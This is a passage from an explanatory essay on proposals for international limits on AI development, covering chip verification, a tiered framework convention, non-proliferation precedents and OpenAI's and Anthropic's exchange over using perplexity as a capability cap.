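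Inspectors would also learn where a rival keeps its most valuable equipment, a problem that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. They hope that devices built into chips will eventually show whether a chip is training a new model or only running an existing one, which would reduce the need for inspections. They also admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest working towards the agreement in stages.

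*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggests a less drastic way to combine limits with a joint project. Countries would first sign a general convention, then add protocols on particular problems. A safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone, license riskier systems, confine very risky ones to an international laboratory and ban the most dangerous. Governments would have to agree on which category a new system belonged in, and a company's profits could depend on the answer. A scientific commission would advise on such questions, but a council would make the main political decisions.

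### The case for non-proliferation

The historical precedents for these plans are uneven. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, University of Oxford, 2024) concludes that only one kind of multilateral control over powerful military technology has a strong precedent, a non-proliferation treaty combined with norms about use, as with nuclear weapons. The paper found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Outer Space Treaty fits this pattern, because countries that gave up nuclear weapons in orbit kept their ground-based missiles.

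This is a serious objection to MIRI's plan, since superintelligence has no obvious substitute. But a non-proliferation treaty that exempted the leading powers, as the nuclear one does, would leave the United States and China free to continue the work that worries MIRI most. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a non-proliferation treaty might work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

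They treat non-proliferation as a possible foundation and keep two other options open. One is verified limits on development, though they doubt that good technical solutions exist for this. The other is an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might mean that countries lose some sovereignty. They think it is too early to say which of the three is most feasible, and recommend steps that would help with all of them.

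### What the laboratories have proposed

The companies that build frontier AI have themselves started to discuss limits. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each stage. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

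OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement would set a floor that no model could go below until its developer had met the safety conditions.

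Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This method could make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

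These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they aren't arguments against limits in general. Laboratories could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, or let experts make the final judgement, as in MacAskill's plan. A voluntary agreement would still not bind a company that refused to sign, and signatories would have a strong reason to leave if a rival began to overtake them.
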